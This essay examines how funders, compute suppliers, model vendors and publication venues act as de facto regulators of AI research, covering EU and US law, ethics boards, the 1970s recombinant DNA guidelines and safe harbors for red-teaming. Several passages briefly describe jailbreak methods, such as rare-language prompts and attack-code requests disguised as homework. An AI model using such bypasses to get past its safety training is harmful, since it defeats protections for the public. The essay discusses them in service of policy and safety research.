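# Journals, funders and vendors as de facto regulators of AI research

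## Who can refuse an AI research project when the law does not

In the European Union and the United States, a researcher usually doesn't need a government permit to build or study an artificial intelligence (AI) system. But the researcher does need money, a model, computers and somewhere to publish, and the funding bodies, AI companies, cloud providers, conferences and journals that supply these things attach conditions. A funder may hold back a grant until the applicants have answered an ethical objection. An AI company may close the account of a customer who keeps asking its model for attack code. When such conditions decide which research goes ahead, the suppliers act as de facto regulators, though no statute gave them that role.

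Some people would rely on this arrangement because the suppliers are close to the work and can change their rules faster than a legislature can. Others would limit it because a private body that can block dangerous research can also block research that is merely unwelcome. Still others would replace it with public law. They differ partly over values, but much of the disagreement is about the facts of how much dangerous work the private rules affect and what happens to researchers who break or sidestep them.

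### What the law leaves open

Suppose a university group plans to build an AI agent that searches computer networks for security holes. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. The agent might help a hospital find a hole before a criminal does, but criminals could use it too. Researchers call such work dual-use because it has a good purpose but its results could also cause serious harm.

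The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, would not apply to the group's work for most of the project. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and this exemption can last for the life of the system. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model, including a company's commercial product, until it is placed on the market or put into service. The legal reference site Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces both paragraphs from the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify compliance, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the old and new wording, shows no change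 to either exemption.

The exemptions have limits that could affect the network agent. Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that probes a copy of a hospital network on the group's own machines stays inside the exemption, but one that probes the hospital's live network may not. If the group hands the agent to the hospital for everyday use, it has put the agent into service for something other than research, and neither exemption applies any longer. Publishing a paper falls outside the Act, which governs systems and models. Cases in between seem to be unclear enough that stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on how the research exemptions work in practice, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website.

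The drafters gave their reasons for the exemption in the Act's preamble. According to *Recital 25* in the online AI Act Explorer, the law should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research and development. The recital adds that exempt research should still follow "recognised ethical and professional standards for scientific research", but it does not name the standards or anyone to enforce them.

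The United States has no comparable federal statute to be exempt from. The closest equivalent is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June. It sets up a voluntary framework through which developers can show the government their most capable models before release, though the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes that the framework is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or publishing new models. That clause limits only section 3 and could not stop Congress from passing a licensing law.

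According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support in Congress as of 15 September, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, held that AI companies "can self-regulate". Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The broadest safety bill that Roll Call described, from the representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would put its duties on large developers of the most advanced models, so a university group with one agent would have no duties under it.

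In section 4 of the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to enter or damage a computer without authorisation. For the group, almost everything depends on whether the network's owner consents, because without consent the agent's test attack is probably a federal offence. But criminal law applies only after the event, and no official reviews the project beforehand to see whether it would break the law.

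### Why ethics boards miss most AI work

Universities have a committee that approves studies on people in advance. In the United States it is called the institutional review board (IRB). The system goes back to the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and its design still reflects that origin.

Most machine-learning projects never come before an IRB. Under the federal Common Rule (*Protection of Human Subjects*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), a project falls under review if a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates it and if it involves a human subject. A human subject is a living person about whom the researcher gathers information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) write in *ESR* that boards such as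 the one at Stanford, their own university, do not regard a project as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour. A company that pays for its own experiments can fall outside the policy even when people take part, unless an agency regulates the work.

Sending more projects to the boards would not close the gap, because the boards are limited in what they may consider. Under the eCFR, the government's online code, a board should leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Bernstein and colleagues distinguish risks to human subjects from risks to human society. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), a work on how company researchers think about the harm their results might do, reports that boards exclude such dangers on purpose, often because the law requires it, and identifies no well-established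 process for handling harms further downstream. The restriction has some merit, since a committee that could veto a study because of what society might one day do with the answer would hold a great deal of power over what universities may find out.

Suppose the network agent is let into a real hospital's systems and opens the staff's email. A board might well treat the messages as identifiable private information and ask how the group will store them and whether the staff agreed. It would not ask what happens if a stranger gets hold of the agent and points it at another hospital. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language technology, notes that reviews in machine learning typically cover projects with human annotators or test subjects. They seldom consider wider effects on society. Some institutions choose to go further. Microsoft Research has run an ethics programme since 2013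 that also considers communities and societies, but Bernstein and colleagues call that breadth rare.

### The four gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a body that controls something researchers need and can refuse to provide it. AI research has four main kinds. Funders include public research councils, charities and universities' own grant programmes. Suppliers of computing power sell or rent out the specialised chips on which models train and run. Model vendors sell access to finished AI models, often through an API, an interface that lets customers use a model while it stays on the vendor's computers. Venues are conferences, journals and preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review).

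Journals, funders and vendors need no special legal power to refuse a project. A conference can reject a paper, and a company can include in its contract a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with its service. Public funders are a mixed case because the state sets the terms, but it does so as the one paying for the research. The IRB system also began as a condition of public funding.

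| Gatekeeper | What it can withhold | When it acts | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Grant money, and eligibility for later grants | Before the work starts, then at reports and renewals | A plan |
| Supplier of computing power | Chips, or an account on rented machines | From the first large experiment onwards | The customer's identity and the amount of computing |
| Model vendor | Access to a model, or to some of its abilities | At sign-up and at every request | The requests and the model's answers |
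| Venue | Publication, and the attention and career credit that come with it | After the work is done | The finished paper, sometimes with code and data |

Timing matters because a project becomes harder to change as it proceeds. Bernstein and colleagues argue that ethical questions belong at the start, before researchers have settled on their data, models and evaluation methods, and they describe funding as a rare moment of leverage inside a university. Conference reviewers come in much later. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) points out that by the time reviewers read a submission, the researchers have usually chosen the problem, collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. Unlike funders, who have only a proposal to judge, reviewers can judge the results. Model vendors and suppliers of computing power can act between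 these two stages, while the experiments are running.

The gatekeepers also differ in what they look for. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares ethics boards, funders and conferences. It separates "narrow" impacts, which arise from the research process itself, from "broad" ones, which include later uses of the result. Ethics boards considered harm early in the research process, but only narrow harm. Funders considered broad impacts early, but mainly asked applicants to describe benefits. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a requirement in 2020 that covered broad impacts, good and bad, but applied late in the research process. None of the three reviewed projects early for broad harms. The comparison leaves out model vendors and suppliers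 of computing power.

The group building the network agent would deal with all four gatekeepers between grant and publication. Funding may be easier to find than for most projects, since Trump's June order had the White House budget office look for federal grant funds that could go to AI vulnerability detection. Before awarding a grant, the funder could ask who will receive the finished agent and how the group will keep it from everyone else. The supplier of computing power could ask the group to prove its identity and to keep the agent's attacks from leaving the rented machines. The model vendor could ask for evidence that the owners of the target networks have consented. Until the vendor has that evidence, its classifier, an automatic filter that sorts requests into allowed and suspect, could block requests for attack code. The venue could ask for an impact statement on the work's possible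 social consequences, and could require the group to publish the paper but release the working agent only to vetted applicants.

### When a gatekeeper is a regulator

A gatekeeper counts as a de facto regulator only when it has a rule, a way of checking whether researchers follow it, and a penalty for those who do not.

Bernstein and colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford, which required applicants to a large AI grant programme to submit a statement of their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from departments including computer science, medicine and philosophy read the statements and asked the applicants questions. The programme released no money until this process was complete. The panel could recommend against a grant, but the programme made the final decision.

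NeurIPS in 2020 is a less clear case. The conference required an impact statement and asked reviewers to check whether it was adequate, but its organisers did not reject papers solely because of the statement. A paper could be rejected, however, if a reviewer used the ethics flag to report an ethical concern about it. Other bodies only advise. In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, issued recommendations on responsible publication that encouraged researchers to think about downstream consequences early and to disclose the risks. It had nothing to withhold from researchers who ignored it, so it was not a regulator in this sense.

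The relevant rules here are those against harm, but gatekeepers, especially venues, have many others. A journal that retracts a plagiarised article, or a conference that bars an author for inventing data, is enforcing a rule against cheating. Such rules protect other researchers and the reliability of the published record, while rules against harm protect people outside research, such as the patients of a hospital whose network goes down. The two kinds of rule can conflict. An honest paper on the network agent would describe the method fully enough for others to repeat the experiment, but the same detail could help an attacker. A venue's success in catching plagiarists is therefore poor evidence that it can contain dangerous work.

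### Four tests

How useful a de facto regulator is depends on four things, two of which are reach and enforcement. Reach is the share of risky work, rather than of all work, that its rules cover. A conference might examine every one of its thousands of submissions and still have little reach if most dangerous projects are inside companies that never submit them. Enforcement is whether the regulator notices breaches and then imposes the penalty. A vendor that bans attacks on other people's networks can't enforce the ban well if it cannot tell a research group's requests from a criminal's.

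Evasion is how easily a researcher can get around a refusal, either by disguising the project or by using a supplier who does not object. A group blocked by a vendor might switch to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's control. Displacement is the movement of blocked work to a route outside the gatekeeper's control. Where displacement is easy, a strict rule may change little except where the research happens.

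Capture means that a gatekeeper's rules come to serve its own interests or those of an outside power. A model vendor that sells its own security product would have a commercial reason to judge the group's agent too dangerous, and a government might press a vendor to refuse work that embarrasses the government. Capture differs from the other tests because it gets worse as a gatekeeper gets stronger. There is most to gain from capturing a body that covers most of the field, catches most breaches and leaves researchers nowhere else to go.

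## The case for relying on gatekeepers

Supporters of relying on gatekeepers value their expertise and their ability to change rules quickly. They also point out that there are few gatekeepers and many researchers, so a new rule at one large conference or model vendor affects thousands of projects at once. The rules also apply across borders, since authors in Seoul and Toronto fill in the same form to submit to the same conference. Some supporters want gatekeepers only to make researchers think about harm, while others want them to shut some researchers out.

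### Making researchers think about harm

In *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues proposed using the "gatekeeping functionality" of peer review. They first posted the essay in March 2018, two years before NeurIPS asked for impact statements. They complained that computer scientists describe the benefits of their work and leave out the harm, as if medical researchers reported on a treatment and ignored its side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals discuss all reasonable effects on society, good and bad, with references. A proposal to automate a common task, for example, would have to consider the people who do that task for a living. As a starting test of what is reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage. Reviewers in many fields could start asking for this discussion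 with the next paper they review.

When research would do more harm than good, Hecht and colleagues wanted authors to look first for a technology or policy that could offset the damage. If authors could find none, reviewers should be very critical of a grant proposal for the work, because taxpayers should not fund research that hurts them. A finished paper should still be published, but hiring and promotion committees should treat a habit of choosing harmful projects much as they treat plagiarism. Although Hecht and colleagues wrote about gatekeeping, they looked to funders and employers for restraint and would not have had a conference reject a paper because it was harmful.

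They answered the complaint that nobody can foresee a technology's uses by arguing that authors already forecast them whenever they promise benefits. That is a good answer to authors who want to predict only benefits, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate. They also expected some authors to paste in stock paragraphs, but thought even those were better than nothing.

Prunkl and colleagues took up the argument after NeurIPS had adopted its requirement. Authors know their own methods, so they may spot uses and technical limits that outsiders would miss. An early warning also gives regulators time to prepare, and a large collection of statements would show where the field agrees and disagrees about risks. But Prunkl and colleagues thought success "by no means guaranteed". Statements might be vague or biased, and might falsely reassure readers. Researchers might come to resent the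 exercise or treat ethics as a formality, and those at companies might feel pressure to play down risks that threaten the business.

Technical experts may not be the right people to forecast social effects. In a British trial, a funder asked applicants for nanoscience grants to list possible environmental, health and societal impacts. Most wrote about relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Some later told interviewers that they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This weakens the claim that gatekeepers are expert, at least for venues that rely on ordinary peer reviewers, who can tell whether an algorithm works but may have no special insight into how people will use it.

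A more basic objection is that an author can write a thoughtful paragraph about misuse and still publish the dangerous method underneath it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that by then it is also too late to change course. Prunkl and colleagues accept this, and reply mostly by describing what can happen afterwards. Researchers who have noticed a harm can work on a remedy or take their next project in another direction, while policymakers can act before the harm occurs. Over time, the habit of reflection might produce a generation of researchers who choose their topics with society in mind. Venues could also reject papers with unsatisfactory statements.

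This reply seems fair when researchers mean well and hadn't thought about misuse. It does little about a researcher who has thought about misuse and goes ahead anyway, and a rule against poor statements would still let through a dangerous paper whose statement is good.

### Shutting researchers out without a statute

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that companies hosting AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules admit only researchers whom an institution vouches for, and then monitor their use. Such tools could help someone make a pathogen. Because many of these tools run behind APIs, the companies already have "natural chokepoints", and they could write the scheme into their terms of service at once, without new legislation. Users who broke the terms would lose access, and the companies would share a list of excluded users to stop them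 from moving to a competitor.

Feldman and colleagues concede that anyone who can download a model can run it without asking, which is an obvious gap in their proposal. Their precedents also depend on law more than the phrase "no new legislation" suggests. They borrow the scheme from banking, where regulators require the identity checks. They also cite the American programme for dangerous pathogens, in which laboratories control day-to-day access but federal law determines which agents are covered and who is barred from handling them. These examples show that private institutions can run such checks, but not that they would do so unprompted. The biology of the 1970s offers better evidence on that point.

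### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. Many of the experiments used *E. coli*, a bacterium that can live in people, and some biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread disease. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan traces the alarm to an experiment that Paul Berg of Stanford proposed in 1970. Berg wanted to splice a monkey virus to a bacterial virus and insert both into bacteria. A worried colleague telephoned to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the plan.

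In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg asked scientists to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. Cook-Deegan knew of no breach of this voluntary moratorium. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume with safety precautions matched to the suspected danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines, issued in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and set precautions for others, ranging from modest ones for organisms thought harmless to airlocks and protective clothing for infectious ones.

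NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, chose guidelines over law. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he thought scientists would accept guidelines more readily and NIH could revise them more easily. Researchers had a professional duty to follow them and could lose their NIH funding if they did not.

The guidelines soon applied well beyond research funded by NIH. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how other federal agencies agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded. According to the National Academies, the guidelines eventually bound every institution that received any federal funding. Canada and several western European countries adopted them too.

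Avoiding a statute was evidently not enough to make the recombinant DNA guidelines quick to change. In Fredrickson's own account, *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH had expected to revise them often but had set no procedure for doing so, partly because it feared that copying the formal procedures of regulatory agencies would make the guidelines inflexible. A new version with a revision procedure took effect in January 1979, and NIH then loosened the rules twice in 1980 and again in 1981.

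### How breaches came to light

Each institution had a biosafety committee, which reviewed proposed experiments and notified NIH or sought its approval where the guidelines required it. By November 1980 these committees had nearly all the responsibility for monitoring, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). NIH's office for the guidelines admitted it was "desperately understaffed". Cook-Deegan describes three cases that tested the system.

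In early 1977, Axel Ullrich, a junior researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that NIH's advisory committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The laboratory's heads announced the result in May without mentioning the breach, which a reporter for *Science* revealed in September. The university and NIH investigated, and nobody was punished. A federal judge in a later patent case questioned the investigations' findings.

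Government records requested by an environmental group showed that NIH had no formal agreement on file for the experiments of Charles Thomas at Harvard, an open critic of the guidelines. NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months before investigators concluded that the problem was paperwork. Thomas lost five months of funding although he had followed the safety rules, while the laboratory in the other case, which had broken them, faced only bad publicity and repeated work.

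NIH punished Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In 1980 Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without approval from UCLA or NIH. The Israeli review committee had approved a plan that did not involve recombinant DNA. NIH withheld $162,283 from one of Cline's grants and attached conditions to the others, and Cline resigned as a department chair. The health department's appeals board, the DAB (1982), upheld the penalty.

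Cline had carried out the experiments abroad with non-federal money, though NIH had paid for some of the early work. The guidelines still applied, because by then they covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution with NIH support. A funder can therefore control work it does not pay for, even in another country, if the researcher or their employer wants its money.

### Why private firms complied

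NIH had no such power over companies. Johnson and OTA, writing at the time, both describe industry's compliance with the guidelines as voluntary, although the National Library of Medicine writes that federal agencies "compelled" private laboratories to follow them. The voluntary account fits better with another OTA publication, *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (1984), which reports that the Food and Drug Administration would not make compliance a condition of approving a product.

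Still, firms were under pressure. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979, and some states and cities passed their own rules. The cabinet secretary responsible for NIH asked regulators to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to industry. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains that no statute allowed the government to impose the guidelines on a privately funded laboratory, but that it could process a patent application faster if the applicant certified compliance.

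OTA found no evidence that companies broke the guidelines, but NIH had no authority to enforce them on companies, and a breach might never have become public. Officials at the time did not think voluntary compliance was enough. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the country.

### How far AI research resembles biology in 1975

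*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from this history that scientists can regulate themselves. But nobody knows whether the guidelines prevented a disaster. *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* reports that by 1984 most experts thought the original fears had been drastically overstated, and more than 85 per cent of American work took place at the lowest containment levels. Obeying the rules had become easy. The precedent is good evidence that researchers will follow a funder's safety rules, but much weaker evidence that such rules can contain a serious danger.

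It helped NIH that most researchers needed its money, that outsiders could often find out about breaches, and that the field was small and took the danger seriously. AI research meets these conditions only in part.

No funder has the position in AI that NIH has in biomedicine. Companies pay for the largest models themselves, so a condition on public grants does not apply to that work. Model vendors come closer to that position for researchers who depend on the most capable commercial models, but there are several competing vendors. The shared exclusion list that Feldman and colleagues propose would make them act like a single gatekeeper.

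Breaches are also harder to see. A recombinant DNA experiment needed living organisms and a laboratory that a biosafety committee could inspect, whereas the group building the network agent may need only computers. If the agent runs on a vendor's model, the vendor can examine every request. If it runs on an open-weight model on the group's own machines, outsiders may have nothing to notice. Biology is a partial exception. Feldman and colleagues point out that most AI-designed molecules have little practical use until someone tests them in a laboratory, which usually means working with an institution. Gatekeeping therefore has better prospects in AI-assisted biology than in AI-assisted hacking.

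AI is also a far larger field than recombinant DNA research was in the 1970s, when a phone call could stop an experiment and the leading figures could meet in one conference centre. NeurIPS alone received more than 11,000 submissions in 2020. Informal pressure can still work within a research group or a narrow specialty, but it seems unlikely to work across a field this large.

Computer scientists also agree less readily on what is out of bounds, and committees can hardly enforce a norm that their field has not settled. The biologists raised the alarm about their own experiments, whereas in computer science the objections can come from others. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 dispute at SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, over a study that measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. After long debate, the programme committee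 published the paper with a note about the ethical concerns at the top.

The biologists also had reason to expect a law if they failed to regulate themselves. Cook-Deegan recalls that in early 1977 people considered legislation inevitable and argued only about what it would say. Congress never passed it, but scientists and companies deciding that year whether to follow the guidelines could not have known that. AI companies in September 2026 had less to fear from Congress, where no safety bill was close to passing.

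## The case that gatekeepers have too much power over researchers

When NIH withheld money from Martin Cline, he could appeal to a board outside NIH. A researcher whose account an AI company closes may never learn why, and can usually appeal only to the company. Critics of private gatekeeping want published reasons, an independent appeal and the same treatment for outsiders as for people with friends at the company.

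The complaint about gatekeepers' power applies most strongly to model vendors, because a vendor sets the rules for research on its own product. Research showing that a chatbot gives dangerous advice helps the public but embarrasses its vendor. An AI company can close a tester's account halfway through the tests, whereas a carmaker can't take back a car that a safety group has bought for crash tests.

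Outside testers matter partly because there are so many of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) estimates that thousands of people are willing to evaluate AI systems, far more than the companies employ or hire to do it. Outsiders also look in places that company staff may neglect. Some found, for example, that they could get past a model's safety training by writing in languages rare in its training data.

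### What seven developers allowed in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues for protecting such testers. Many of the co-authors test AI systems themselves, so they have first-hand knowledge of the problem and a stake in it. The paper focuses mainly on red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary might to find its faults. A common method is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

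In a comparison of seven developers' policies as of March 2024, all except Cohere prohibited many of the methods that red teamers use. The prohibited activities included "adversarial testing", bypassing safety guardrails, and generating hate speech, misinformation or abusive images. A researcher testing whether a model will write hate speech has to ask for it, which breaks these rules. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported any harmful output immediately and used it only to document the result.

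Some of the companies offered a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith. Most of these promises covered only traditional security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account.

| Developer | Safe harbor in March 2024 | Reasons given for a block | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | Little or none | Yes |
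| Google | None | Some | None found |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Little or none | None found |
| Inflection | None | Some | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | Little or none | None found |
| Midjourney | None | Little or none | Yes |
| Cohere | No formal one, but allowed attacks that testers reported | Little or none | None found |

Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. A researcher could follow every published rule and still lose the protection if the company decided they had not acted in good faith.

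Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so those cases can't be checked. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

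Midjourney was the most frequent offender. OpenAI, by contrast, often enforced its policy laxly, and many researchers tested its models without losing access. But a researcher could not know in advance whether the company would enforce the policy.

### How much research the rules have deterred

In the experience of Longpre and colleagues, many researchers started red teaming only after seeing others do it, and then copied them. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they were unsure what they could publish. Researchers also had a reason to choose milder tests, such as producing offensive text instead of offensive images.

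These are impressions from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that the sample is skewed towards people who went ahead with safety research and leaves out those who were too worried to start. It can't show how many studies the rules prevented.

Nobody seems to have counted the AI studies that researchers dropped for fear of a ban. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with 22 people who had made or used red-teaming datasets, comes closer than most work. One of them, a doctoral student in the United States, reported that OpenAI had banned their lab's API access because a study generated and evaluated harmful content. But the interviews were about how people do red teaming, and one ban among 22 volunteers is weak evidence of how common bans are. Like the earlier sample, this one probably missed researchers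 who gave up before producing anything.

*Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes a practical obstacle to testing health chatbots. To see what patients see, researchers have to run many conversations through the ordinary website, where terms of service and bot detection hinder them. The API is easier to use, but it may leave out the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and the website's safety filters. Researchers who obey the rules may therefore test something different from what the public uses.

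Some figures come from research on social media. Zelin (2023), in *Highly nuanced policy is very difficult to apply at scale*, surveyed researchers who study extremist material online and found that up to 60 per cent had lost accounts or content to takedowns. However, those researchers may have continued their studies, and extremist videos trigger automatic filters in a way that most AI research does not. Longpre and colleagues also cite a 2023 Ars Technica report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, for fear that Elon Musk would sue them. This is evidence of deterrence, but by a company whose owner seemed ready to sue. AI vendors' rules plausibly deter some researchers too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

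### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. In the United States, a company might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. OpenAI has already made a similar allegation in court. When the *New York Times* sued it over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

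A company can waive only its own right to sue. In some countries, generating certain kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose, and only a government can promise not to prosecute. The US Justice Department made a limited promise of this kind in 2022, when it announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

Under a technical safe harbor, a vendor promises not to suspend or restrict a researcher's account for good-faith testing. Suppose the university group with the network agent wants to test whether a vendor's model will write attack code when the request is disguised as homework. With only a legal safe harbor, the vendor couldn't sue the group but could still cut off its access, and the group might lose the model for all its other projects.

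Both commitments would cover any behaviour the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and dangerous advice. In return, researchers would report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so the company could fix them. They would also have to leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service.

### If bad actors claim good faith

Vendors can reply that criminals would call themselves researchers. A request for attack code looks much the same whoever sends it, and a vendor can't take back a harmful answer once the user has it. Some scientists do hide what they are doing. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off users who had concealed their location and purpose, though it did not know whether they meant harm. Sayash Kapoor, a lead author on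 the safe harbor proposal, accepts in VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* that companies may have good reasons to ban some uses. He objects to applying the same terms to a malicious user and a safety researcher.

The reply is a weak objection to a legal safe harbor, because a court can judge the researcher's conduct afterwards. A criminal who used the model to attack a hospital would have broken the rules, so claiming to be a researcher would not protect them.

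This objection is stronger against a technical safe harbor, because if a vendor stops policing an account whose owner claims to be a researcher, the harm may occur before anyone examines the claim. Longpre and colleagues suggest that vendors could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities and non-profits, decide which researchers get protected access. Each body would have its own API keys and would answer for any misuse of them. Meta had already given researchers access to social media data through a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan.

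Vetting by outside bodies would take the decision away from the company, but it could exclude a new set of people. Longpre and colleagues warn that a company might choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. Even if it chose many, an independent artist like Southen might have no university to vouch for him.

They also suggest reviewing suspensions afterwards. Researchers would register their plans with the company in advance, including any forbidden topics they meant to test. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff could compare its activity with the registered plan and suspend it if they still had concerns. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within a fixed time such as 30 days. This gives criminals less to exploit, because the company can suspend an account before any review. A wrongly suspended researcher would still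 lose up to a month, and the draft criteria again favour people at recognised institutions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly proposes protecting researchers from lawsuits and suspensions if they can show that they followed published conditions. It notes that companies could make these promises by contract, without waiting for a law. It is still unclear whether such promises would increase misuse, and Longpre and colleagues themselves called for more evidence.

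### What companies have adopted since

OpenAI was the first company to act. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter asking other companies to act. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. However, the brief drew on the 2024 comparison, so it is weak evidence about what had changed since.

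The biggest advance on paper is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code published in July 2025 to help developers of the most advanced models comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. This includes both protections that Longpre and colleagues wanted. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

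OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Even at the companies that signed, the promise may not protect a researcher who buys an ordinary account and starts testing. It appears in a passage about evaluators who receive free access from the company, which chooses them using its own published criteria. The drafters also expected the safety and security chapter to apply to only about five to fifteen developers, so a specialist image company such as Midjourney may well fall outside it.

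In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the ordinary terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and concluded that the terms would still prohibit research into how users get round guardrails. A company can make exceptions in a separate disclosure policy, as OpenAI had done, but a researcher who reads only the terms would not know about them.

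Davidson and colleagues found that companies' terms could also block research other than red teaming. Anthropic barred customers from building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, while OpenAI's equivalent clause covered only workplaces and education. A psychologist who wants to measure loneliness in social media posts might therefore break Anthropic's terms but not that OpenAI clause, although OpenAI's separate ban on profiling could also cause trouble. OpenAI required its approval for national security work, but Davidson and colleagues could find no direct way to request it. They proposed a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. They had not interviewed affected researchers, so their work does not show what research the terms have actually blocked.

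Other schemes depend on a company's willingness to take part. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a platform through which companies pay people to report security flaws, launched a standard safe harbor for AI testing. It protects researchers only where an organisation has adopted it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbor into the contracts of evaluators who work inside an AI company, though this would make negotiations longer and more expensive. Such a clause could help invited evaluators, but it would not protect researchers the company would rather keep out.

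### Appeals in 2026

Appeals processes have become easier to find since 2024. Longpre and colleagues had found none at Anthropic, which now publishes figures on appeals. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine or ten appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about one for every thirty.

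The increase could mean that the company made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. The figures can't give an overall error rate, because few banned users appeal and some may be criminals who see no point in trying. They also don't show how many of the users were researchers. OpenAI allows appeals too, but its policy sets no deadline or criteria for the decision, according to ConductAtlas, a site that annotates companies' terms.

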